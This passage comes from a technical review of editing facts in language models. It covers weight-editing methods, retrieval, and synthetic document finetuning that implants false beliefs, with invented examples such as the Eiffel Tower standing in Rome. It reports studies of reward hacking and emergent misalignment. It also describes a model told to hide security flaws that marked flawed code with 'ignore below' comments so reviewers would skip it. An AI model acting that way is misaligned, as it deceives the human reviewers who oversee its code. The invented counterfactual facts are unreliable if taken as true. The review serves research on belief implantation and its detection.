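Here $v$ is the teacher's most probable next token, $p^*$ and $p_\theta$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and $\tau$ and $\kappa$ are thresholds. As an invented example, suppose that $\tau$ is 2, $\kappa$ is 0.5, and the response so far is "The Eiffel Tower stands in". If the teacher gives "Rome" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.05, the logarithm is about 2.9, so the teacher writes "Rome" and the student continues from there. Once the student gives "Rome" a probability of 0.6, the logarithm is 0.4 and the student writes the token instead. In one experiment, the share of tokens that the teacher wrote fell from 26.8 to 1.7 per cent within three rounds of training.

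The full loss adds the ordinary passage loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]-\lambda\log p_\theta(c\mid x)$$

where $y$ is the response that student and teacher wrote together, $y_{<t}$ is the part of it before token $t$, and $\lambda$ is 1.

Adding HPSE to LoRA on Qwen2.5 raised the multi-hop score from 32.0 to 54.7. In one case, the passages described Louis XV as a follower of Christian Science and Ibn Saud as its founder. The model with HPSE connected the two facts, while the model with LoRA alone gave the religion from the passages but named an invented mystic, Madame de Valois, as its founder.

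The simplest version, in which the teacher writes no tokens and there is no passage loss, had a multi-hop score of 33.3. Letting the teacher write tokens raised this to 52.0, and adding the passage loss instead raised it to 51.3. Either change alone produced most of the gain, and using both added only about three more points.

The gains also shrink as edits accumulate. On Qwen3-8B, LoRA with HPSE averaged 66.4 on the two MQuAKE measures after one request, but only 10.4 after 50 sequential requests. Both tests cover only facts that the passages contain or imply. Unlike EVEDIT, they don't measure whether the model can identify what a passage leaves undetermined.

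### Editing hundreds of passages in a row

*ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on long sequences of edits. Like AnyEdit, it makes a separate edit at the end of each chunk of a passage, but it ends the chunks at unusual keys. A key, as in ROME, is the vector that the edited layer uses to look up a value.

The advantage of an unusual key follows from ROME's matrix $C$, which describes the keys in ordinary text. To change the value for a key $k$ by a vector $r$, an edit must disturb ordinary text by at least

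$$\frac{\lVert r\rVert^2}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

In the toy example for ROME, $C$ had 4 and 1 on its diagonal. Adding a push of 5 towards "Rome" gives a penalty of $25/0.25=100$ at the common key $(1,0)$, but only $25/1.25=20$ at the rarer key $(1,1)$. ManiEdit also restricts each new change so that it has little effect on the keys of earlier edits.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues edited 500 UnKEBench passages into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one after another, and compared the model's output with the passages. They measured similarity of meaning with BERTScore and overlap of wording with ROUGE-L.

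| Method | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| UnKE | 9.45 | 8.12 |
| AnyEdit | 9.80 | 15.94 |
| MOSE | 75.13 | 31.72 |
| ManiEdit | 76.63 | 39.43 |

MOSE, an earlier method for long sequences of edits, scored close to ManiEdit on meaning, but the edited model lost its other abilities. After 500 edits, its accuracy at classifying sentence sentiment was near zero, compared with 94.2 per cent with ManiEdit and 93.8 per cent before editing.

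These results are good evidence that the model was preserved, but weaker evidence that it learned the facts. A ROUGE-L score of 39 is far below the 100 that exact recitation would get. Both measures are also sensitive to general resemblance, so an output that put the tower in Milan could score almost as well as one that put it in Rome.

### Leaving the weights alone

In EVEDIT, putting the events in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged scored best for small numbers of events. Ren and colleagues compared this approach with changing the weights on ELKEN, another collection of events, in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). For the methods that change weights, they had GPT-4o split each event into triples. They told it to make every triple a complete, standalone fact with a specific relation and a short object, and to separate details such as time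 and place.

One worked example in those instructions shows how easily this loses information. In the event, Paul Wight founded NexGen Technologies in Bergen and appointed Martin Allen as chief executive. The sample answer has two triples, one for the founder and one for the chief executive, and omits both Bergen and the fact that Wight appointed Allen.

The retrieval baseline, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), stores the original text of the events and adds the relevant events to the prompt. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after each event alone or after all the events in sequence. The columns for unrelated questions show the percentage of correct answers, so even the unedited model scores well below 100.

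| Method | Form of the request | About the event, one edit | About the events, sequence | Unrelated, one edit | Unrelated, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 7.1 | 7.1 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| ROME | Triples | 17.4 | 0.0 | 23.4 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | Triples | 14.6 | 14.2 | 40.6 | 20.0 |
| GRACE | Event text | 6.4 | 6.4 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| SCR | Event text | 43.6 | 53.0 | 52.6 | 50.9 |

SCR had the full text while ROME and AlphaEdit had only triples, so differences in their scores could come from the form of the request or from the method. The form can't explain all of the differences, though. GRACE, which stores internal states outside the model's weights, also had the event text and did no better than the unedited model. On single facts from zsRE, where there was no event to split into triples, AlphaEdit answered 69.5 per cent of the edited questions correctly and SCR 84.4 per cent.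 On questions that required using those facts, AlphaEdit scored 8.6 per cent and SCR 46.4 per cent. Fine-tuning on the full event text and running SCR with the triples would have better separated the effect of the form from that of the method.

SCR had the best average in every setting, but not the best score on every measure. With single edits, Qwen3-14B answered 68.5 per cent of the edited questions correctly under ROME and only 49.3 per cent under SCR. Retrieval also slows every later answer, because the system has to search its store and the model has to read a longer prompt. An edit to the weights takes longer to make but doesn't slow later answers.

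In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) had already made the general case against relying on weight edits. They reject the premise that a language model can serve as a store of facts that people keep up to date. They think retrieval has a better-defined aim because it separates the memory for facts from the model's skill with language and inference. Someone who updates a document knows exactly what has changed. Editing, they warn, could encourage people to trust models for facts when they shouldn't, and they want developers to avoid applications that depend on editing. But they accept that it has helped explain how models work.

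Hase and colleagues reply that models in many applications should be able to learn new facts over time, and that people should be able to control a model's individual beliefs. A document store can't do this for someone who runs a downloaded model without the store. It also leaves the old fact in the weights, and that fact may conflict with the retrieved text, as Pinter and Elhadad acknowledge. Finally, to study how a model behaves when it holds a particular false belief, a researcher needs the belief to be in the model.

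Judging by the experiments, retrieval is the better choice when the developer controls the prompt and only needs current answers. But the developer still has to decide what the stored document should say. If it is just "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", a model that retrieves it has no more reason than an edited model to conclude that the tower stood in Paris in 1950.

### What a passage leaves out

The relocation notice doesn't reveal who wrote it. It could come from a newspaper, a city government or a website of hoaxes, and the training loss would be the same. The source should matter a great deal to a reader who is free to doubt the notice. Take the earlier starting credence of 0.0007 that the tower has moved to Rome, and suppose that a publication would print the notice with a probability of 0.9 if the move had happened. If the publication would also print it with a probability of 0.001 when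 there had been no move, the reader should believe in the move with a credence of only

$$\frac{0.0007\times0.9}{0.0007\times0.9+0.9993\times0.001}\approx0.39$$

For a more careful publication, with 0.00001 in place of 0.001, the result is 0.98.

A user can name the source in the passage, but the loss trains the model to reproduce the name like any other text and doesn't indicate how far to trust the source. The user also can't easily mark some sentences as less reliable than others. Even if the date of the move is a guess and the move itself is certain, training pushes the probability of both towards 1.

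The loss also treats all tokens alike, including those the user doesn't care about. In the notice, "Rome" is the point of the edit, and "beside the Tiber" may be incidental. If the model later places the tower on one of Rome's hills, the user may not mind, but a test made from the passage would count that as an error.

Small details can also have consequences. The passage about Elvin Penner includes a Grammy for Song of the Year but doesn't make clear which year Penner won it. An edit meant only to teach the model which artists Penner writes for therefore also implies that a real songwriter may not have won the award that year.

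## Writing a set of documents in which the fact is true

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) replaces the single passage with thousands of documents from a world in which the fact is true. For an edit about the Eiffel Tower, the documents might include guidebook pages, news reports and complaints to the mayor of Paris. A second language model writes them, so the user only has to describe the world. The edited model then trains on them with the ordinary next-token loss, as if they were more pretraining text.

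In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) extended a pipeline from two earlier studies and tested whether models come to believe the documents they are finetuned on. They count a model as believing a fact if it behaves consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts. They leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense.

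### From a description to a corpus

The table follows the pipeline from start to finish, with invented examples for the Eiffel Tower.

| Stage | What it produces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Universe context | A detailed description of a world in which the fact is true | Three paragraphs on how the tower came to Rome |
| Key facts | Short statements that summarise the belief | "Paris sold the Eiffel Tower to Rome in 2016" |
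| Document types | Kinds of text in which a key fact might naturally appear | School worksheets |
| Document ideas | A more specific plan for a document of that type | Pupils compare the cost of moving the tower with the cost of repairing it |
| Documents | Several full texts for each idea | Three different worksheets |
| Revision | A critique and a new version of each text | A worksheet with the year of the sale corrected |
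| Training | The edited model | A model that sends tourists to Rome |

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used 11 key facts, 75 document types for each fact, 40 ideas for each type, and between 1 and 10 documents for each idea. That makes 33,000 ideas and, at an average of 5.5 documents per idea, about 180,000 documents, all based on one universe context.

Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened belief. In a June 2025 correction, they reported that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had never received the universe context. Some drafts therefore contradicted that context, and revision had been repairing them. With the bug fixed, revision still helped, but less.

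### Closing gaps on purpose

A universe context can answer questions that a bare statement leaves open. Slocum and colleagues, who used the same kind of pipeline in *Believe It or Not*, give the example of a false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. The claim alone doesn't settle whether the year on Earth would change or some mechanism would preserve it.

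The law alone doesn't settle this. For a planet on a circular orbit of radius $r$ around a star of mass $M$, the time for one orbit is

$$T_{\text{square}}=\frac{2\pi r^{3/2}}{\sqrt{GM}},\qquad T_{\text{cube}}=\frac{2\pi r^{2}}{\sqrt{G'M}}$$

The inverse cube law needs a new constant $G'$, because $G$ has the wrong units. If $G'$ has the same numerical value as $G$ in metres, kilograms and seconds, the Earth takes about 387,000 of our years to orbit the Sun. Someone could instead choose $G'$ so that the Earth's year stays the same, but then the year on Mars grows from 1.88 to 2.32 Earth years, which contradicts centuries of observations. Whoever writes a universe context can pick one of these worlds, or invent a reason why nobody noticed the difference.

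Such a description can contain a lot of detail. Slocum and colleagues print one context for the false claim that financial traders unconsciously prefer prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The context names a discoverer, Elena Marconi, and a year, 2018. It explains the preference by claiming that human brains find these proportions natural, and it cites 14 million trades and a set of brain scans as evidence. It also describes how trading firms now build the effect into their software.

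A short context for the Eiffel Tower could look like this:

> The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome, beside the Tiber. Gustave Eiffel's company built it in Paris for the World's Fair of 1889, and it stood on the Champ de Mars until 2018. Rome had no part in its construction. By 2015 the tower needed repairs that Paris could not afford, so the city sold it to Rome in 2016. Crews began taking it apart in 2018 and finished rebuilding it in March 2020, at Rome's expense. The restaurant Le Jules Verne moved with the tower, and a public garden now covers the old site. Tourists who want to climb the tower fly to Rome. Photographs from before 2018 show it in Paris, and out-of-date guidebooks still list it there. The Louvre and the other sights of Paris have not moved.

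The context answers the questions about the restaurant and who paid, which the relocation notice left open. It also connects the events with "so" and "because", causal information that separate triples lose. The model was trained on many texts that put the tower in Paris, and the last paragraph of the context explains why those texts exist. The sentence about the Louvre is a deduction anchor because it identifies knowledge to hold fixed.

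Closing these gaps adds claims the user didn't ask for. If the user only wanted the tower to be in Rome, the model will also learn from the documents that Paris can't pay for repairs. The context could avoid this by giving a different reason for the sale, but any reason adds something to the edit.

### Testing how deeply a model believes

Slocum and colleagues wrote universe contexts for 24 facts and sorted the facts into four classes by how plausible they would be to a model beforehand. The last column of the table comes from a probe of the model's internal states, explained below.

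| Class | Facts | Example | Did the stricter probe detect the false facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US tariff plan of April 2025 never took effect | None of them |
| Events before the training data ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Two of the five |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
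| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The first class needs some caution because one of its entries, as printed, is that attackers killed or injured Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, which really happened.

For each fact, they trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. The synthetic documents had about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million in total, and cost about $80 per fact to generate. They compared SDF with two other methods. One was AlphaEdit, with each narrative split into triples. The other left the weights unchanged and put the false fact in the system prompt, the instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the best one.

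The first group of tests measures **generality**, or whether a model uses the false fact in tasks that don't ask about it directly. For the false claim that cakes bake best at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, the researchers asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompted models and SDF models both used most of the false facts, and AlphaEdit's models mostly didn't. SDF did worst on egregious facts.

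When asked to repair an underperforming trading program, the model with the Fibonacci fact cited Marconi's 2018 research and added the invented effect to the code. The false facts also held up equally well when SDF models were questioned in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. AlphaEdit edits, by contrast, transferred poorly from English to Hindi or Urdu.

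The researchers then tested whether the models would keep the false facts when challenged. In one test, they told a model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they gave it a text based on the false fact and asked what was wrong with the text. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while SDF models kept most of theirs, apart from some egregious ones, and often defended them with details from the universe context.

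Qwen3-32B is a model that reasons in writing before it answers. For six of the facts, letting it reason for up to 1,200 tokens had almost no effect on belief. The model switched between accepting and rejecting the fact partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

**Internal representation.** A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal states to separate true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained one on ordinary facts and applied it to the implanted ones. After prompting or SDF, the probe classified most of the implanted false statements as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most egregious falsehoods.

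For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. This probe learns to recognize implanted falsehoods, and it detected most of them, missing only the most plausible, as the table shows.

Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact, because the probe may have picked up traces of the synthetic documents' style. Those documents contain far more words for surprise than ordinary web text does. The researchers also excluded answers that the judge marked as ambiguous from the behavioural scores, so a model that hedged on half the questions could still get a high score on the rest.

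### Which features of the documents matter

The corpus is the edit request, so changing one feature of the corpus at a time shows which parts of the request have an effect. Slocum and colleagues did this for several features.

The most informative comparison held the corpus at 40,000 texts and varied how many different prompts had produced them. At one extreme, every text was a paraphrase of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about the fact as well as models trained on varied documents, but they did much worse on indirect questions, such as those about bakery budgets. The paraphrases contain the same information, so the difference must come from the settings in which the documents place it. For example, a school worksheet about the cost of moving the tower includes a small piece of reasoning from the fact, which a paraphrase of the context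 lacks.

The document format also seems to help. Plain explanatory texts about the false fact did worse than documents such as news articles, even when the number of tokens was the same.

To find out which qualities of a document matter, the researchers started with poor drafts. Some contradicted the universe context, some were vague about the fact, and some contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They had Claude improve one quality at a time. Making the documents consistent with the context, or more direct about the fact, strengthened belief considerably. Making them more realistic strengthened it much less.

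The model's belief in the fact stayed the same whether the researchers rewrote the finished corpus with famous people and institutions, with believable invented ones, or with none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief on some tests, though doing so also made the documents more generic.

Adding documents helps up to a point. In tests with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Belief in egregious facts kept increasing with more documents. For plausible facts, repeating a smaller corpus several times worked about as well as adding new documents, but egregious facts needed new ones. For example, one egregious fact was that 94 per cent of code reviewers skip sections marked with an "ignore below" comment. With the amount of training held constant, belief in it fell from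 80 to 50 per cent when the corpus shrank from 40,000 different documents to 2,000.

Slocum and colleagues began every document with a sentence warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which claims were false. Belief in egregious facts fell, but belief in the others hardly changed, even though the same kind of model, when asked, could easily tell from the warning that the documents were untrustworthy.

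A careful human reader would trust a text much less if its source were unreliable, as with the relocation notice. Here, even explicitly labeling the text as false had almost no effect for plausible claims, so a user can't rely on labels to control how much a document influences the model.

Slocum and colleagues found one instruction that did prevent models from believing the false facts. They trained models on chats in which the system prompt called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the trained models didn't hold the false beliefs. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

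### Facts that contradict basic knowledge

SDF failed to implant some facts, however detailed the context was. Before training, the researchers measured the probability that the unedited model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions about each fact. This probability accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation in SDF's success on most tests.

A model can seem to believe the least plausible facts in one setting and not in another. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about inverse cube gravity, and it then used that law to solve a physics problem. But when they showed it descriptions of the true and false universes together and asked which was more likely, it chose the true one. This was their strictest test, and belief on it fell steadily from claims about events after the training cutoff to egregiously false claims.

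A belief about "ignore below" comments came apart in the same way. Wang and colleagues implanted a stronger version of it, that human reviewers always skip the marked code, and gave Claude a system prompt that told it to hide security flaws in users' code. After SDF, the model sometimes put such a comment above the flawed code, evidently so that no reviewer would look there. Yet when it compared the two contexts, it almost always recognised the claim as false. The documents had made the fact available for use without making the model endorse it on reflection. (Putting the claim in the system prompt had the same effect on the code, so this example didn't need SDF.)

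The Eiffel Tower edit probably falls between the classes. The move is an imaginable recent event, like the false sports news, but the tower's place in Paris appears in far more text than a golfer's contract does. A version in which Eiffel built the tower in Rome would contradict much more, including photographs of the tower in Paris in the 1920s. That version would presumably be closer to egregious facts such as the Berlin Wall being a hoax until 1989.

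### When the fact comes up uninvited

A universe context describes what is true, but not when to mention it. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained with an early version of their method brought up the implanted fact far too often. One false fact was that a US advisory committee had voted unanimously for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, after strong trial results. When asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model trained on this fact suggested a character who reviews the Relyvrio results after losing a sister to ALS.

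Training rewards this habit. If every document in the corpus is about Relyvrio, the best guess about any new text is that it will be about Relyvrio. Mixing in an equal number of web texts lowers that guess to one half. To lower it further, the researchers put a fixed tag in front of each synthetic document and left the tag out of the loss. For a document $d$, training then lowers

$$-\log p(d\mid \text{tag})\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad -\log p(d)$$

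A model that fitted the mixture perfectly would write about Relyvrio whenever the tag was present and never at the start of an untagged text. In practice, the tag and the web texts together greatly reduced unwanted mentions and did little to weaken the models' belief in the fact. The final models still mentioned the topic somewhat more often than the original model did.

The models also often revealed the implanted fact when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. Words of surprise are common in the synthetic documents, so the models may have learned that the fact is surprising, even though the universe context did not include this. Slocum and colleagues advise telling the model that writes the documents not to present the fact as unexpected.

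Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had the opposite problem. According to *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, their models could recall an implanted fact when asked but often ignored it during a task. They therefore dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web texts too. Making the documents closer to the task also helped. For example, if the test is to reorganise a TypeScript program, a document about what European regulators require when someone does this is more likely to work than one about the regulators' general preference for cautious programming, which may have no effect.

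The same could happen with the tower. A model may generate the answer that Paris sold it and still include it in a three-day tour of Paris, because none of the documents was an itinerary. The user can add itineraries to the list of document types, but has to think of them first.

The model that writes the documents also tends to reuse details. Apollo's synthetic data at one point contained the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times. If the engineer who moves the tower has that name in half of the documents, the edited model will probably learn it as a fact. Apollo responded by supplying random names and a list, which it calls an "anti-universe", of things that must not appear in the documents. For the tower, such a list might rule out a replica on the old site and any named engineer.

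Revision may not catch these additions, because it compares each document with the universe context, and a detail the context doesn't mention can't contradict it. One document could give the purchase price as 300 million euros and another as 2 billion, and both could pass.

### Invented names and the sense of what is real

Universe contexts often invent people, companies and institutes, and the documents treat them as real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that training on such documents can make a model worse at telling real things from fictional ones. They call this reality drift. To test for it, they asked models to complete sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", using a made-up name that appeared in none of the documents, and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional".

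In the main experiments, the documents described AI models with one of four unusual behaviours, such as promoting themselves. Ordinary SDF on the chat version of Qwen3-14B raised the probability the model assigned to Harry Potter being real from 1 to 55 per cent. For the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, the probability rose from 3 to 53 per cent.

Nutter and colleagues suspected that the damage came from disturbing the model's later training, in which it had learned to be a coherent assistant. They therefore trained on the documents at an earlier stage. Developers first train a base model on a huge amount of text and then post-train it as an assistant. Grafting computes the weight change $\Delta$ by running SDF on the base model and adds that change to the finished assistant:

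$$\theta_{\text{grafted}}=\theta_{\text{post}}+\Delta$$

This approximates training on the documents and then repeating the post-training, which would take far more compute. The table gives averages over the four behaviours for Qwen3-14B, on a scale of 0 to 100. A gap is the average probability of "real" for real things minus the average for the others.

| Measure | No SDF | SDF on the assistant | Grafting |
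|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that names invented in the documents are real | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| Gap between real and made-up things | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Gap between real and famous fictional things | 84.8 | 38.6 | 63.0 |
| Strength of the trained behaviour | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |

Ordinary SDF and grafting both installed the invented names, but grafting did about two thirds less damage to the first gap. Grafting also produced a weaker behaviour. The difference was small here but large in Llama 3.3 70B, where the score was 74.6 after ordinary SDF and 42.5 after grafting.

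The researchers also tried five false facts in Qwen3-14B. Grafting implanted them a little less strongly, scoring 82 against 93, and avoided 73 per cent of the drift on made-up names. For someone who wants to edit a fact, this result matters more than the results for behaviours, though five claims in one model are a small sample.

The document tag also reduces the drift. Models trained with ordinary SDF gave made-up things an average probability of 27.7 per cent of being real with the tag, compared with 58.8 per cent without it, but the tag weakened the trained behaviour by 12.8 points. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, named authorities did not increase belief, so a user could also leave invented names out of the universe context. Whether this would prevent the drift is untested.

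### A belief that fails in later training

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested an implanted belief by looking at what the model learned next. They studied reward hacking, in which a model in training gets a high score by cheating, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to cheat this way sometimes also become hostile or deceptive in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A known remedy is to tell the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but it behaves much better in other situations.

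Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could replace this instruction. They generated about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) in which reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents and an equal amount of web text, using the document tag. The model then passed tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues. It expressed the belief when questioned directly and indirectly, kept asserting it in a debate, and rated its own cheating more favourably.

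Next, they trained the model by trial and error on 103 coding problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. They gave each resulting model a misalignment score from 0 to 1, averaged over ten measures.

| Model before the coding problems | Runs | Misalignment after learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 5 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Trained on the documents | 4 | 0.37 to 0.55 |

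The documents made the outcome worse, although the model seemed to have accepted their message. The remedy in the prompt did work in the same setting. Jose and Stastny suggest that the corpus strengthened the association between reward hacking and misalignment, and that this outweighed any protective effect. Their printed sample document shows one way this could happen. It first retells, as a warning, the story of an AI agent that drove a boat in circles to collect points, and then explains how engineers learned to love the exploit.

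In a contrasting experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views that had not been associated with it before. Models that then learned to reward hack adopted those views. SDF could create a new association that steered later learning, but it failed to override an existing one.

A counterfactual edit nearly always has to override something the model has already learned. A corpus about the tower's move from Paris to Rome would mention Paris in almost every document, so training on it could strengthen the model's association between the tower and Paris even if the model passed every question about Rome. Later training might then make that association show in the model's answers. Nobody has tested this on the location of a building, and factual beliefs may behave differently from beliefs about what is acceptable.

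### Going back to one sentence

SDF needs a new corpus and a new training run for each fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make one corpus and one training run work for any fact. They generated roughly 10,000 false facts, each with a universe context and 200 to 500 documents. They then trained Qwen3-8B on the documents, putting the relevant fact before each one in a special field of the prompt. They wanted the model to treat any new sentence in that field as true.

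They counted an answer as a success if it followed the fact and didn't cite the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts that the model hadn't trained on, the success rate rose with the number of training facts:

| Facts used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |

Beyond 100 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, but success was lower on facts from two public collections.

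For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger also trained 25 separate models by ordinary SDF, each on 10,000 documents about one fact. The single model did nearly as well as these on questions about consequences and on rough estimates, for most kinds of fact. It did worse when a user pushed back and on events after its training data ends, which it tended to attribute to the prompt. But it kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones, which the separate models lost.

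To check whether the model internally represented the facts as false, Sutradhar and Roger decoded its internal states into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". When the prompt contained a false fact, the original model produced many of these terms, while the trained model produced about as few as it did for a true fact. They then rewarded the model for following the fact without citing the prompt. This improved the scores, but they warn that scores are harder to trust once a model has trained on them.

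With this method, the edit request is again a single sentence, because universe contexts are used in training but the user of the finished model doesn't write one. In the printed examples, the model's answers cite invented authorities for the new fact and dismiss the true account as out of date. Given only "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", the model would also have to generate a history, which could have the tower moved to Rome in one conversation and built there in the next.

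## Saying what must stay the same and testing the result

An edit request specifies what should change, but the user also wants every other answer to stay the same. Nobody can list all those answers, so researchers use a sample. The table shows the usual samples, with the Eiffel Tower edit as the example.

| Sample | Example | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | "When was the clock tower built in London?" | The model also moves the Louvre to Rome |
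| Neighbouring subjects | "The Louvre is located in the city of" → "Paris" | The model answers "Rome" when asked who built the Eiffel Tower |
| The model's old probabilities on chosen texts | The next-word probabilities after "The Eiffel Tower is" | Any change on other texts |
| Statistics of ordinary text | The keys that an edited layer computes for Wikipedia text | Changes to subjects that Wikipedia rarely mentions |
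| Protected weight directions | The directions that those keys use most | Changes to subjects whose keys lie in other directions |

The web texts that researchers mix into synthetic documents have a similar purpose.

### Questions near the edit and far from it

A test finds more damage when its questions are closer to the edit. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) is the first version of the study that paired edits with entailed and neutral statements. After an edit with its method, 63.5 per cent of answers to random questions stayed the same, compared with 47.9 per cent of answers about another property of the person the edit was about.

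Wrong answers also changed more often than right ones. On zsRE, about 25 per cent of the wrong answers changed after an edit, compared with 4 per cent of the right ones. Testing an edit only on questions that the model answers correctly will therefore understate how often the edit changes other answers, although a change from one wrong answer to another may do little harm.

Choosing test questions by topic doesn't find all the damage from an edit. When Hase and colleagues edited thousands of true-or-false claims in a small model, one at a time, they saw no pattern in the other claims on which the model's judgement changed. Each of the worst 5 per cent of edits made the model wrong about at least 211 of about 10,400 claims.

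*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) selects test facts by how similar their internal representations in the model are to the edited fact's. The results only partly support this method. The paper measures damage by the change in perplexity, which rises when a model assigns a true statement a lower probability. After 50 ROME edits to random subjects, perplexity changed by 981 for the most similar facts and 922 for facts that a database links directly to the edits. But it changed by 995 for facts with no chain of similarity to the edits, so the damage was almost everywhere.

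*Beyond Local Edits* (2026) tests how well an edit preserves knowledge in the model's embedding space, where vectors represent words and facts. The test uses no lists of questions. Methods such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit often succeed on more than 90 per cent of edits in the usual benchmarks, but they had clear weaknesses on this test.

### Mentioning the edit first

In CounterFact's test with neighbouring subjects, an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux should leave Montesquieu's as French.

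*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) made this test stricter by putting the edit before the question. In this version, called CounterFact+, the prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right answer is still "French". The table shows the percentage of prompts that GPT-J passed after single edits. FT-L fine-tunes one layer and limits how far the weights can move.

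| Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83 | 63 |
| FT-L | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The added sentence probably matters because ROME ties the new value to the subject's name, "Darrieux", which the original prompt about Montesquieu doesn't contain. Once the name is in the text, the edit takes effect there, and the model can draw on it for everything that follows. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, for example, used ROME to place the Louvre in Rome. When the text mentioned the Louvre first, GPT-2 Medium completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such edits "loud facts". The same thing could easily happen in a chat where someone asks about an edited subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and then about something else.

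The unedited model also did 20 points worse on the new prompts, probably because models tend to repeat recent words. Subtracting those 20 points leaves about 26 points of ROME's drop, 22 of MEMIT's and 5 of FT-L's attributable to the edits. FT-L has the best score on CounterFact+, but it does worse than ROME and MEMIT on rewordings.

Both versions of this test compare only two answers. After the Louvre edit, "Vatican" also became more likely, which comparing "Paris" with "Rome" can't detect. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities of every possible next token. For ROME on GPT-J, the divergence was about five times as large on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact.

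### Penalties and protected directions

Instead of only testing for side effects, a method can try to prevent them. MEMIT chooses the change $\Delta$ to its weights $W$ by minimising

$$\sum_i\lVert (W+\Delta)k_i-v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j\lVert\Delta k_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum runs over the edits, each with a key $k_i$ and a new value $v_i$. The second runs over keys $k_j$ from ordinary text, usually Wikipedia, and penalises any change to their values. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this preservation matters relative to the edits, and it isn't part of the edit request.

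Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked whether the usual locality tests can detect changes in $\lambda$. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct at several settings and tested neighbouring subjects in two ways. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Setting | Old answer more probable than the new one | Most probable next token unchanged |
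|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3 | 100.0 |
| $\lambda=1{,}500{,}000$ | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| $\lambda=15{,}000$, the usual setting | 87.7 | 76.8 |
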